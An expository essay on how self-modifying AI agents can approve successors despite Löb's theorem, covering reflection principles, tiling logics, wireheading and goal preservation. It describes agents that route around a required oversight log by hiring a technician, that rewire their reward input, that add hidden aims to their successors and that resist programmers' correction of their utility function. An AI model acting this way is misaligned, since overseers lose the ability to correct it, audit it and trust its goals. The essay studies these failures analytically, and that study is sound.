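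These assumptions lead to reflection as follows. For any formula φ, PA proves every sentence of the form "if y codes a proof of φ(x) in PA, then φ(x)", where x and y are particular numbers. If y codes such a proof, PA proves φ(x), and otherwise PA proves by calculation that y codes no such proof. Adding all these sentences to PA as axioms therefore yields no new theorems, and by invariance it adds no new commitments. But every instance is now an axiom, so by the assumption about generalisation, a person who accepts PA is committed to the statement for all x and y, which is the uniform reflection axiom for φ.

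Neither assumption is strong by itself. Invariance holds if accepting a theory commits one to nothing beyond its theorems, and for theories like PA, whose axioms follow a fixed pattern, the assumption about generalisation adds nothing that the theory doesn't already prove. Together, they allow the step from "PA proves each instance" to "every instance is true", which is again the step from ∀n □A(n) to ∀n A(n), with the requirement that the proofs be easy to produce. Someone who doubts that accepting PA justifies this step has as much reason to doubt the two assumptions together. The derivation therefore shows what the thesis depends on, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone who rejected it.

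The philosopher Walter Dean argues that some people can coherently accept a theory and decline reflection for it. His examples include finitists, who accept only reasoning about finite objects and calculations. William Tait identified finitist reasoning with primitive recursive arithmetic, a theory weaker than PA. Adding uniform reflection to that theory produces all of PA, including induction for statements about infinitely many numbers that no calculation can check, so a finitist who accepted reflection would have to give up finitism. Dean's argument is a good reply to the claim that everyone who accepts a theory is committed to reflection for it. But it doesn't apply to someone who accepts PA because its axioms are true of the numbers, since that reason already implies that its theorems are true.

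The thesis is also harder to state for the theories that agents in this literature use, because the derivation needs a name for each object the theory describes. Every number has a numeral, but most sets have no name in the language of ZFC. Using names for the finite numbers only, Łełyk and Nicolai obtain reflection for ZFC about numbers but not about all sets. When they add a name for every set, their assumptions become too weak to imply anything new.

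If commitments carry further commitments, they also accumulate. Łełyk and Nicolai prove that their principles justify repeating uniform reflection through every stage below ω², and they conjecture that the principles reach at least ω^ω. Weaver objects to any such stopping point. If somebody can show that a rational person would accept every statement on some list, the rational person can see this too, and can then go beyond the list by asserting that it is consistent.

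Weaver directs this objection at accounts of predicativism, the view that mathematicians must build sets up from below. On the usual account, a predicativist can use Kreisel's procedure to reach every ordinal below Γ0 but not Γ0 itself. The ordinals that lead up to Γ0 form a simple sequence, and the argument for moving from one to the next is essentially the same each time. Weaver argues that anyone who understands induction should be able to accept the whole sequence at once and so reach Γ0.

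Weaver also questions whether the individual steps are sound. Proving that a is an ordinal notation means proving that induction along a works for sets. But to trust the theory at stage a, a predicativist needs induction for the property "everything provable at stage b is true", which the language of these theories can't express. Getting from the proof about a to trust in the theory at a therefore takes some further assumption. Together, Weaver's two objections create a dilemma for defenders of the usual account, because the steps below Γ0 fail if the predicativist lacks this assumption, and a predicativist who has it can go past Γ0.

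Weaver asks how someone could accept every instance of an inference and yet not accept the general statement behind it. This would be strange in a person, but a program can easily work this way. A designer can write code that lets the agent act on A once it has proved □A, even if the agent cannot prove □A → A. Weaver's objection is a good one against a description of what rational people accept, but it gives no reason to expect a program to go beyond its rules.

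The commitment thesis has the same limit, because it concerns what a reasoner ought to accept, while a verifier accepts whatever its code accepts. The thesis applies more strongly to the designers. Their safety argument assumes that T is sound, which implies Con(T), so they rely on an axiom they have not given the agent. They could add Con(T) by hand, but their safety argument for the new agent would assume that T+Con(T) is sound, so they would again rely on an axiom the agent lacks.

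## What a proof about a goal leaves unprotected

Suppose T is sound, as the designers believe, and the agent has found a way past the Löbian obstacle. Then every successor it approves meets the criterion in the target theorem. But the successor may also have other aims, and a valid proof about the parent's goal is compatible with many of them.

### Barnacles

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff consider an agent with a goal G that builds a successor with the goal "G and B", where B is some further demand. The successor takes an action only after proving that it achieves both G and B. Any such action achieves G, so the parent's argument for this successor works as well as it would for one with the goal G alone. The guarantee about G therefore still holds, even though the goal system has changed. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call an addition like B a barnacle, after the animals that stick to ships' hulls.

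A barnacle that does no harm by itself can become harmful when a successor adds another. In the register example, suppose A0 also demands that the larger of the two numbers it writes go in the first register. It writes 6 and 2 instead of 2 and 6, and still earns $20. But A0 may then build a successor that keeps this demand and adds another, that the smaller number go in the first register. Writing 2 and 6, in either order, is the only way to avoid the $1000 loss, and neither order meets both demands. The new agent never finds an acceptable action, so it takes its fallback forever and earns nothing. Every proof along the way was still correct, because the target theorem only required a payoff of at least $0.

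Expected utilities leave similar room for barnacles. If the greenhouse fallback is worth 0.70 and the best available routine is worth 0.90, the verifier will accept a successor that scores 0.71 and spends the rest of its effort on B. An agent that insisted on the best action would reject this barnacle because it lowers the score, but it could still accept any barnacle that leaves the score unchanged.

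An intruder who controls the suggester can add any demand that doesn't affect EU, but can't make the agent do worse than its fallback as measured by EU. For example, if EU measures only the crop, a successor that sends the greenhouse's camera pictures to the intruder scores the same as one that keeps them private.

### Hard-wiring the goal

Putting the definition of EU in read-only memory and forbidding any successor to change it preserves the text of the goal, but that text affects the successor's actions only through other code that reads it. A successor could leave the file intact and never open it, or use it to pick the actions with the lowest scores. It could also evaluate the file's formulas with a model of the greenhouse in which the variable for tomatoes counts weeds.

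To prevent all this, designers would have to freeze the code that reads the file, the model that supplies its inputs and the planner that acts on its output. These are the parts that a self-improving agent most needs to improve. New cameras, for example, require a new model of the greenhouse, which has to connect the old variable for tomatoes to a new kind of data. Freezing the file does not ensure that this connection is right.

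The target theorem is a better test because it depends on the value of a successor's behaviour under the parent's EU. A successor that picks the lowest scores fails even if it has kept the file intact, and one that rewrites the file in a more efficient notation can pass. But barnacles can also pass, because the test is based on behaviour.

### Stricter rules for changes inside the agent

Designers might instead demand more of self-modifications than of other actions. Let R be the requirement that the agent keep a log its programmers can read. A change to the agent's own code must serve G and preserve R, while an action in the outside world only has to serve G.

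Suppose the log takes up 2 per cent of the agent's computing time, so the greenhouse would do slightly better without it. The agent is not allowed to delete the logging routine, but it can hire a technician to install a version of the software without the log, because hiring a technician is an outside action and this one serves G. The agent could also get rid of R without trying to, by ordering an ordinary upgrade that happens to leave out the log, and its rule for outside actions would give it no reason not to order it.

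Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, described similar workarounds in a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). A system with a built-in revulsion to changing its own code may treat that revulsion as a problem to solve if a change would serve its goals. It might build proxy agents to run the altered computations, or add a layer of software on top of its code and change only that layer.

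Yudkowsky and Herreshoff conclude that an agent should judge all its actions by the same criterion, whether an action changes its memory or moves a vent. This fits what they call the naturalistic principle, that an agent should treat itself as part of the world. Designers who want a readable log then have to include it in G, so that hiring the technician also counts as a loss. This is harder than protecting a routine, because they must define what it means for programmers to have an accurate record of the agent's decisions.

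A split criterion is attractive because it can avoid the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an agent must prove good(b) in T before taking an outside action b, but before changing its code must prove only that the new code follows these same two rules. A1 can prove that A0 follows them by reading A0's code. It never needs the reflection step, so Löb's theorem does not block the proof. The chain of successors can continue indefinitely without weakening T.

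But A1 then approves A0 without showing that A0 will do anything worthwhile. The earlier rule, which trusted any successor with the same verifier, theory and goal, had the same fault, and its agents put off pressing the button forever. The split also makes A1 judge the same program differently depending on where it runs. A1 may overwrite itself with A0's program, but building a second computer to run that program is an outside action, which requires a proof that A0's actions will be good, so the obstacle returns. A designer could extend the lenient rule to every agent that A1 builds, but would have to say whether that includes a thermostat that A1 programs or a company that it hires.

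### What the axioms refer to

Even a single criterion for all actions has to be about the right things. PA and ZFC are first-order theories, so "for all" in their axioms ranges over objects such as numbers or sets. A model of a theory is a structure that satisfies its axioms. Gödel's completeness theorem shows that a first-order theory proves exactly the sentences that are true in all its models. Designers usually have one model in mind, but the axioms have others, such as the models of PA that contain nonstandard numbers.

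An argument associated with the philosopher Hilary Putnam produces unintended models for a theory on any subject. One can take the intended model of a theory about a greenhouse, swap every tomato with a stone, and reinterpret each word to match, so that "ripe" applies to the stones that replaced ripe tomatoes. Every sentence that was true before is still true, so no further axiom in the same language can rule out the reading in which the goal is about stones.

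If the axioms are true of real tomatoes, the agent's theorems are still true of them, even if they are also true of other things. The problem arises when a successor inherits the axioms and has to connect them to the world again. The first agent's cameras and software connected its words to tomatoes. If the axioms mention only colour, size and shape, a successor with new cameras could keep every axiom and apply the word "tomato" to red plastic balls. To rule this out, the first agent has to prove something about the successor's cameras and how the successor uses them, as well as about its axioms.

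Designers may also describe the wrong goal from the start. Suppose the rewards in a Gödel machine's utility axioms are scores that a gardener enters every evening after inspecting the crop. If the machine can prove that a wire to the reward input would deliver the highest score at every step, it can prove that it should connect the wire. Once it does, its rewards no longer depend on the crop, which can die even though the axioms are true and the proof is valid.

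Omohundro's example is a chess robot with a register that counts its wins. If its utility function is the number in the register, the robot can raise the number without playing. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that such a machine's goal was always the number and has not changed, and that the designers were mistaken about it. On this view, a proof that the goal stays the same would not prevent the failure, because the goal does stay the same.

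In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) studied four kinds of ideal agent with access to a "delusion box", a device that gives an agent control over its own inputs. The box defeated the purpose of three of them: one that seeks reward, one that pursues goals stated in terms of its inputs, and one that tries to predict its inputs. Only the fourth, which seeks knowledge, behaved as intended.

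Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, propose that an agent use the reward signal as evidence about which utility function it should have. They remove the incentive to tamper with the signal by restricting the agent's actions, using a restriction defined in terms of the agent's own beliefs. Designers therefore don't have to list every form of tampering, but they still depend on the agent's beliefs about what rewards indicate.

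### Whether an agent would choose to keep its goal

These gaps would matter less if agents had their own reasons to keep their goals. Omohundro thinks nearly all of them would, because the best way to maximise a utility function is to keep maximising it. An agent that loves books would not accept a change that made it burn them. *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) calls such tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the tendency to preserve goals "goal-content integrity" and limits it to final goals, since an intelligent agent will often revise its subgoals as it learns.

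Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. An agent is irrational about means if it has a goal and does not take the steps that the goal requires. Once it has abandoned the goal, not taking those steps is no longer irrational in this way. Philosophers have long debated a related point, and on one account discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality*, a person who intends an end but not the necessary means can restore coherence by dropping the end.

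This objection is reasonable against a claim about what rationality forbids, but it does little to predict what a particular machine will do. A program that scores every available action by its present utility function will usually give a low score to replacing that function. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to study agents with randomly selected desires, and still finds a bias towards choices that preserve those desires. The important question for a designer is how the machine calculates the value of its future.

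Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) address this question in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* with a model in which every action has two parts. One part affects the world, and the other selects the agent's next policy (its rule for choosing actions) or its next utility function. The agent values an action as the expected utility of the present step plus γ times the value of everything after it, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

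In the main example, an agent plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible utility. For illustration, suppose that each step is one game, a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, the agent wins half its games, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Its expected future utility is then 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), or 5. Suppose also that after changing its utility function, the agent would play carelessly and never win again.

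Everitt and colleagues define three ways of calculating the value of the change:

| Value function | Which utility function scores the future | Whose policy chooses later moves | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | Either | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | The present one | The future one | 5 | 0.5 |

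A hedonistic agent makes the change because its future self will then rate every game at 1. Everitt and colleagues prove that always making this change is optimal for such an agent, whatever else it does in the world. The agent might end up caring only about its own survival, so that it can keep getting the high ratings.

An ignorant agent assumes that it will go on choosing moves as it does now, so it is indifferent to changing its utility function and might do so by accident. Designers can easily produce such an agent if they picture it as standing outside its environment. A realistic agent foresees that its successor would play badly, and it counts the lost games as losses. If it made the change, it would get 0.5 for the game in progress and nothing for later games, so it leaves its utility function alone.

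The main theorem says that if a realistic agent's initial policy is optimal by the realistic measure, every later policy it adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. The proof goes one step at a time. The model gives every observation a positive probability, so adopting a policy that would act worse than the original after some observation would lower the expected value of the present choice, and an agent with an optimal policy would not adopt it. Bill Hibbard had shown in 2012 that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, but this is true of ignorant agents too. The newer theorem is more useful for safety because it covers every optimal policy.

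The theorem protects the agent's actions more than its goal. The agent may replace its utility function with a different one, including one with needless additions, provided that its actions remain equally good by the original. Its later policy may also be bad in situations that its own choices prevent from arising. The theorem also does not cover tampering with observations, so a realistic chess agent might keep its utility function but make the chess program report false wins.

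The model also assumes that the agent knows the consequences of each modification. A proof-based agent would have to prove these from its axioms, so it would meet the Löbian obstacle again. Demski and colleagues have since sketched tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility without requiring proofs.

A realistic agent also has to be very good at maximising. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) study agents whose choices may fall short of the best by a small amount. Suppose the chess agent tolerates a loss of 0.1. It could install a successor that plays properly for 38 games and then stops trying. The later games are worth 5 × 0.9^38 to it now, or about 0.09, which is within its tolerance. If the agent couldn't modify itself, it would choose again at the 39th game, when the remaining games would again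 be worth 5.

Tětek and colleagues prove that in the worst case the loss grows exponentially with time, and faster when the agent discounts the future more heavily. By contrast, a perfect maximiser with a slightly wrong utility function loses no more by modifying itself than it would otherwise. The danger comes from the imperfect choices about the future that every real agent sometimes makes.

### When keeping the goal is a mistake

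An agent that keeps its goal serves its designers well only if they specified the goal well. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist its programmers' attempts to correct a badly specified utility function. If the programmers intend the utility function to change as the agent learns what people value, the agent will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns. It may also remove a routine that makes it try unfamiliar actions, because exploration usually lowers expected utility in the short run. Omohundro predicted this behavior, and the theorem guarantees it.

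An agent can also have reasons of its own to change its goal. Omohundro gives three exceptions to his argument. A utility function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the agent for the time that its stored utility function is zero. Part of the function might take up so much memory, and matter so rarely, that deleting it is worthwhile. Finally, an agent might deter attackers by adding a desire for revenge and letting them see it, an exception Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman. Bostrom's similar list also includes cases in which others simply have preferences about the agent's goals.

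Miller and colleagues expand on the case of deterrence. They argue that an agent will usually have reason to change its utility function only if three conditions hold: the change scores well by the old function, the agent cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe its utility function. For instance, two agents might have to agree on how to divide $100, and get nothing if they fail. If one visibly changes its utility function so that it is extremely averse to accepting less than $80, the other will probably let it have $80. If both do this, they get nothing.

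Miller and colleagues argue that changing the utility function can itself be part of an agent's best behaviour by the old function, because others respond to the function and not only to the agent's actions. Changing only its actions may therefore earn the agent less. An agent that secretly kept its old goal would do better still, but observers would have reason to look for signs of this.

These examples do not refute the theorem about realistic agents, because Everitt and colleagues assume that the environment's responses do not depend on how the agent modifies itself. An opponent who can read the agent's utility function breaks this assumption. The agent in the $100 game gives up its utility function because it still judges the future by that function and correctly predicts the results of the change. The same formula that makes a chess agent keep its goal when no opponent can read its utility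 function can therefore make it abandon that goal when rivals can.

How often this would happen depends on the other agents around it. Miller and colleagues expect an agent that is far more powerful than all others to have little reason to change its goals. An agent among a few others of comparable power would probably make some changes. If many agents competed so fiercely that a slight disadvantage was fatal, and they failed to agree on limits, the survivors might give up almost everything they originally cared about.

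A series of such changes can reverse a goal entirely. In one example, an agent that values only paperclips allies with one that values only thumbtacks, and each adopts a utility function that values both equally. They then meet a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its preferences. By their shared utility function, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The first agent now wants a universe without paperclips, even though it approved each change by the goal it had at the time.

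A proof that the alliance would increase the expected number of paperclips could have been sound, provided that meetings of this kind were unlikely enough. It would have protected the average outcome but not the agent's goal of maximising paperclips. Miller and colleagues suggest that the agent could add a clause to its new utility function that forbids any later change that is worse according to the original one. But if the agent's earlier versions can influence which goals it may adopt later, a prospective ally has to worry about those versions too, so the thumbtack maximiser would have less reason to trust the agent.

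## Logics in which successors keep the same strength

An agent can keep its goal through thousands of rewrites only if its logic allows an approval for each one. In the descending chain of theories, every approval used up one level of reflection, and the levels ran out. Löb's theorem does not require them to run out. It prevents a consistent theory from proving its own soundness. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) explains that Gödel's second theorem also rules out circles. If T0 proved T1 consistent, T1 proved T2 consistent and T2 proved T0 consistent, T0 could combine the three proofs to prove its own consistency. But a sequence of theories that never returns to its start can be infinite.

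### An endless line of theories

Suppose the theories are numbered upwards, so that they cannot run out. For each n, let Un be PA with the axiom

∀x (□φ(x) → φ(x))

for every formula φ(x), where □ means provability in U(n+1). An agent that reasons in U0 could approve a successor that reasons in U1, which could approve one that reasons in U2, and so on forever. Each definition mentions the next theory, but Stiennon's note covers exactly this case and shows that the theories are well defined.

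Unfortunately, they are all inconsistent. Let E be the sentence "at least one of U0, U1, U2 and so on is consistent". PA+E proves the following:

1. Some Un is consistent, by E.
2. Un proves that U(n+1) is consistent, by its axiom for 0=1.
3. Un therefore proves E.
4. Un also contains PA, so it proves everything that PA+E proves.
5. Since Un is consistent, PA+E is consistent.

PA+E has now proved its own consistency, so it is inconsistent, and PA therefore refutes E. Since PA proves only truths, no Un is consistent. Łełyk and Walsh credit the general result to Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay. It applies to any list of theories containing PA if a program can produce the list and PA proves, for all n at once, that each theory proves the next one consistent.

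Marcello Herreshoff's repair, which appeared in the 2013 paper with Yudkowsky, lets PA confirm any single link in the line without being able to prove that all the links hold. Let ψ(n) be the statement "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF", where ZF is ZFC without the axiom of choice. Let Hn be PA with the axioms

ψ(n) → ∀x (□φ(x) → φ(x))

where □ means provability in H(n+1). If ZF is consistent, ψ(7) is true, and PA proves it by examining the number 7. H7 therefore proves the full reflection axioms for H8, and an agent that reasons in H7 can approve a successor that reasons in H8. But "ψ(n) for every n" is Con(ZF), which PA cannot prove. Step 2 of the argument above then fails for an unspecified n.

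Herreshoff's theories are consistent if ZF is. The proof is carried out in ZF and starts by supposing that ZF is inconsistent. Let N be the smallest number that codes a proof of a contradiction. Then ψ(N) is false, so the extra axioms of HN add nothing to PA. H(N−1) is PA with reflection for PA, H(N−2) is PA with reflection for that theory, and so on down to H0. ZF proves that all these theories are consistent, because it can define truth for arithmetic and check that the ordinary numbers satisfy them. ZF therefore proves that if ZF is inconsistent, H0 is consistent, or equivalently that if H0 is inconsistent, ZF is consistent.

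If H0 were inconsistent, ZF could verify the contradiction and deduce its own consistency, which only an inconsistent theory can do. So if ZF is consistent, H0 is too. The consistency of the later theories then follows one by one, because a consistent theory that contains PA never wrongly proves another theory consistent. Albert Visser found a sequence with the same property in 1988, and Łełyk and Walsh reconstruct it with the same test on ZF.

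Each Hn is strictly stronger than H(n+1), so successors get weaker. But none is weaker than PA with its reflection axioms, so even the millionth successor can prove Goodstein's theorem.

The drawback is that every Hn proves that ZF is inconsistent. The proof uses the theories Kn, where Kn is Hn with Con(ZF) added as an axiom. Con(ZF) implies ψ(n) for every n, so Kn has the full reflection axioms for H(n+1). If H(n+1) refuted Con(ZF), reflection would make Con(ZF) false, contradicting an axiom of Kn. Kn therefore proves K(n+1) consistent, and PA can prove this for all n at once. The five-step argument then applies to these theories, so every Kn is inconsistent, which means that every Hn proves ¬Con(ZF).

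This false theorem is enough to make the agent in the button example wait forever. The version at step n reasons in Hn, and waiting installs a version that reasons in H(n+1). Reflection supplies the line of the proof that ZFC lacked, so each version proves that a later one will press the button. Hn also proves that the wait ends at step N, where N codes the contradiction in ZF, because the version at that step has no grounds for trusting the next one and presses the button itself. But N could only be a nonstandard number, so no real version reaches that step.

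### One theory with an unknown number

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper also contains a proposal by Benja Fallenstein, parametric polymorphism, in which every version of the agent uses the same theory. Its language has an extra symbol, κ, for a whole number whose value the axioms never settle. The theory Pκ consists of PA and, for every formula φ(κ), the axiom

κ > 0 → (□φ(κ) → φ(κ−1))

where □ means provability in Pκ itself. A proof about κ therefore guarantees the same thing only about κ−1.

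Every theorem of Pκ is true whichever standard number κ stands for, by induction on that number. If κ is 0, the new axioms are true because "κ > 0" is false. Suppose all the theorems are true when κ is k. When κ is k+1, the new axioms require only that φ(k) be true for every theorem φ(κ), which we have just supposed. The axioms are therefore true when κ is k+1, and so are the theorems.

Löb's theorem does not make Pκ inconsistent. When φ is 0=1, the axiom becomes "if κ > 0, then Pκ is consistent". Pκ would therefore prove its own consistency if it proved κ > 0, but it cannot prove κ > 0, because its theorems are also true when κ is 0.

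An agent can approve an exact copy of itself if its fallback is provably safe and it takes any other action only after proving in Pκ that the action avoids disaster for κ steps. If κ is 0, the agent has nothing to prove. Otherwise, building the copy takes one harmless step, and the copy then takes either the fallback or an action it has proved safe for κ steps. By the axiom, such an action is safe for κ−1 steps, which together with the building step makes κ. The copy can approve another copy by the same argument, so no later version needs a weaker theory.

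Designers looking at this agent from outside can conclude that disaster never happens, because the agent's theorem is true for every value of κ, but the agent itself cannot conclude this. It works to keep the world safe for κ steps without being able to prove that κ is at least 1. It also counts each later version's κ as smaller than its own, so the first version calculates that the hundredth plans only κ−99 steps ahead. Yet the hundredth version has the same code and plans for κ steps.

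If the agent's goal is that somebody press the button within κ steps, it presses the button immediately, because it cannot rule out that κ is 0. A designer who wants to allow some delay can add the axiom κ > 100. The agent can then trust a successor whose axiom is κ > 99, which can trust one whose axiom is κ > 98. The permitted delay shrinks with every version, as it does with an ordinary deadline.

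Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented a related idea, model polymorphism, in working software. They used higher-order logic (HOL), which several proof-checking programs share. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), they matched HOL with a model of it built inside HOL, so that terms have the same meaning in both, and showed that statements of a certain kind are true if the inner system proves them. Model polymorphism lets a user repeat this kind of reasoning several times in a row. Fallenstein and Kumar had in mind systems that replace themselves, including the replacement mechanism, while always keeping some safety property. Their work shows that a proof checker can handle this kind of logic, though they did not build a self-improving agent.

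### True theories for goals about what never happens

Herreshoff's theories are false because they ask for too much trust. The axioms of Hn cover every theorem of H(n+1), including the false one about ZF. Fallenstein, describing work with Paul Christiano, keeps the condition and replaces reflection with consistency. Let Sn be PA with the single axiom

ψ(n) → Con(S(n+1))

where ψ(n) now concerns proofs in ZFC. The earlier argument again shows that all the theories are consistent if ZFC is. This time they are also true, because the only axiom that Sn adds to PA states that a consistent theory is consistent.

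Consistency is enough for one important class of statements, those of the form "this program will never do X". Let D(k, l) be a property of two numbers that a program can check, and let φ(k) be "for all l, D(k, l)", which has this form. A consistent theory that contains PA never proves φ(k) when it is false. PA can prove this, so Sn, which proves S(n+1) consistent, can also prove that φ(k) is true whenever S(n+1) proves it.

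For example, let D(k, l) be "if the agent takes action k, the greenhouse stays below 45 degrees up to step l". If a computer could in principle simulate the greenhouse and everything that affects it, a finite calculation can check each case. Saying that D(k, l) holds for every l means that if the agent takes action k, the greenhouse never reaches 45 degrees. "No disaster up to step l" works the same way. For any goal of this kind, an agent that reasons in S0 can approve one that reasons in S1, and so on without end.

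The theories still get weaker, since Sn proves that S(n+1) is consistent and S(n+1) does not prove this about itself. But Fallenstein points out that the loss is small by the usual measure of strength, which assigns each theory an ordinal. The ordinals cannot rise along the sequence and cannot fall forever, so they eventually stay constant. Fallenstein conjectures that every theory in the sequence has the same ordinal as PA.

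None of these theories proves Goodstein's theorem, because a true axiom of the "never" form does not help PA to prove it. Designers who want to prove more mathematics could start from ZFC and let ψ(n) concern proofs in a stronger theory, such as ZFC with an inaccessible cardinal. For those content with PA, Fallenstein shows that ψ(n) can instead concern proofs of a contradiction in S0 itself. The sequence is then consistent if every theory obtained by repeatedly adding consistency statements to PA is consistent, so there is no need to rely on ZFC.

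Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to some comparisons of expected utility. They treat an action's utility as a weighted sum over future steps, where each step is worth between 0 and 1 and the weights have a finite total. Suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. If the first three steps of a new greenhouse routine contribute 0.50, the remaining steps can add at most 0.125, so the routine is worth at most 0.625. If the first three steps of the fallback already contribute 0.65, the routine is worse.

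If programs can compute all the values and weights exactly, then whenever an action is worse than the fallback, a long enough calculation of this sort shows it. So "the action is at least as good as the fallback" means "no such calculation ever shows that the action is worse", which has the required form. This makes the repair much more useful, because the agent can now have ordinary goals such as a good crop, as long as it gives distant harvests less and less weight.

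### How far true theories can go

Some goals are more complicated than "never X". "Somebody eventually presses the button" requires one event, and "every alarm gets a response" requires an event for each alarm. A theory is 1-consistent if every program it proves to halt does halt, and such a theory never proves a false statement of either form. Łełyk and Walsh report a theorem by Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh that a program can list an endless sequence of 1-consistent theories, each of which proves that the next is 1-consistent.

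An agent that used such a sequence could sometimes rely on a successor's proof that some version will press the button, but the versions could not all wait forever. If every version waited because of such a proof, the theories would have proved the false statement that some version presses. So if each version has a limited time to decide, at some step the proof that the next theory is trustworthy must be too long for the current version, which then presses the button.

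Pakhomov and Walsh also found that this approach fails for goals such as "from some day on, the greenhouse never overheats". A theory that proves no false statements of this form is 2-consistent, and no program can list an endless sequence of 2-consistent theories that each prove the next one 2-consistent. Łełyk and Walsh do construct such sequences using definitions that no program can follow, but self-improving agents can't use them. If each agent writes the next one's code, a program could list all their theories by running the first agent.

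Designers therefore have two options for goals of this kind. They can use theories like Herreshoff's, in which each theory implies that whatever the next one proves is true, but these theories also prove falsehoods. If they instead require theories that prove no falsehoods of this form, some agent in the line will be unable to give its successor the same endorsement.

### Giving up addition or multiplication

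Another approach lets a theory prove its own consistency but removes some of its arithmetic. Willard (2001), in *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles*, calls a system self-justifying if it proves its own consistency and is in fact consistent. Any system can be made to meet the first condition by adding an axiom which states that the system, including the axiom itself, is consistent. Adding such an axiom to a theory like PA makes it inconsistent, so Willard looks for systems that remain consistent with the axiom added.

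Willard's systems depend on not proving that certain operations are total. An operation is total if it always produces a result, so addition is total if any two numbers have a sum. The systems express x + y = z as z − x = y, and treat multiplication similarly through division. Because subtraction and division never produce a number larger than the ones they start with, the systems can express facts about sums and products without assuming that larger numbers always exist.

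Löb's argument needs that assumption because it joins two proofs into a longer one with a much larger code number. A theory that cannot prove that large enough numbers exist cannot carry out this step in general.

Willard's system ISREF(A) keeps all the theorems of the "never" form from a theory A, such as PA, rewritten with subtraction and division. But it cannot prove that addition or multiplication is total, or even that every number has a successor. Under its axioms of self-trust, if ISREF(A) proves a sentence, and the proof mentions no number above i, then the sentence holds when "all" and "some" range only over the numbers from 0 to i.

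To show that these axioms are true when A is PA, suppose that one fails, and take the failure with the smallest i. Some proof then has a conclusion that is false in the domain of numbers from 0 to i. The ordinary axioms remain true in that domain because they contain no operation that takes a number in it to a number outside it. The proof must therefore use a self-trust axiom that is false there. That axiom fails for some j smaller than i, which contradicts the choice of i.

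With these axioms, ISREF(A) proves its own consistency. If it proves that some number has a property that a program can check, it can conclude that such a number exists. For other sentences it has a weaker principle, which Willard calls tangibility reflection. If an exact copy of the agent proves "for every l, no disaster happens up to step l", the agent can conclude that no disaster happens up to step 1,000,000, because it can name a number at least two larger. It can do the same for any other number it can name, but cannot conclude that disaster never happens. Willard proves that no consistent system with these theorems about subtraction and division can have the unrestricted principle for all "never" statements.

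ISREF(A) cannot be strengthened much. Robert Solovay, extending a theorem by Pavel Pudlák, showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency if it also proves that every number has a successor. Willard's system IS(A) does include addition as a total operation, but it proves its own consistency only with respect to semantic tableau proofs, which can be enormously longer than ordinary proofs because they don't use intermediate lemmas.

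Willard wanted to know how people find the confidence to prove theorems when no ordinary axiom system can prove its own consistency. He was not writing about self-modifying agents, and he concedes that his systems are awkward. Their limits are severe for a self-improving agent, which could not prove in ISREF(A) that every step has a next step, or that a counter in its successor's code can always go up by one. Designers would have a way to trust a copy's proofs, but they would lose much of the reasoning that shows what the copy will do.

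### Assertible instead of true

Weaver's own repair keeps ordinary arithmetic and adds a predicate, Assert(φ), meaning that φ has a perfect rational justification. One axiom, capture, allows the step from φ to Assert(φ). Others let Assert distribute over "and", "or" and "for all". The system leaves out release, the step from Assert(φ) back to φ, and it does not assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false.

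Both omissions are necessary. Consider a sentence L that amounts to "L is not assertible". If L holds, capture makes it assertible, which contradicts L, so L is false. Adding release would make the system inconsistent, because the falsity of L would then imply that L is not assertible, which is L again.

A further axiom makes every basic axiom of the system assertible. Weaver then proves, inside the system, that everything the system proves is assertible, by going through any proof line by line and checking that each rule leads from assertible sentences to an assertible one. The system's consistency is therefore assertible too. Löb's theorem does not apply, because the conclusion is always Assert(φ) rather than φ itself.

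The new predicate affects what an agent does only through a rule that Weaver adds to the agent's code: whatever the agent may do after proving φ, it may also do after proving Assert(φ). If a copy working as the agent's assistant has proved φ, the agent can infer Assert(φ) and act without reading the proof. If the base theory is true, the system never proves Assert(φ) when φ is a false sentence of arithmetic, so the rule is safe for arithmetic sentences. A consistent base theory is not enough, because the system proves Assert(0=1) when it starts from PA+¬Con(PA).

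An assistant that only reports theorems is easier to trust than a successor that acts. For successors, Weaver adds an endless list of numbers κ1, κ2, κ3, ..., each exactly one more than the next. Ordinary numbers can satisfy any finite part of the list, so adding the whole list causes no contradiction, even though ordinary numbers cannot fall by one forever. The first agent may act if it proves the statement that its action leads to the goal, with κ1 layers of Assert in front of that statement. The second agent needs κ2 layers, and so on. When the second agent has such a proof, the first agent gets κ2 layers from it and one more from trusting it, which makes κ1. The first agent may therefore activate the second, and both reason in the same theory.

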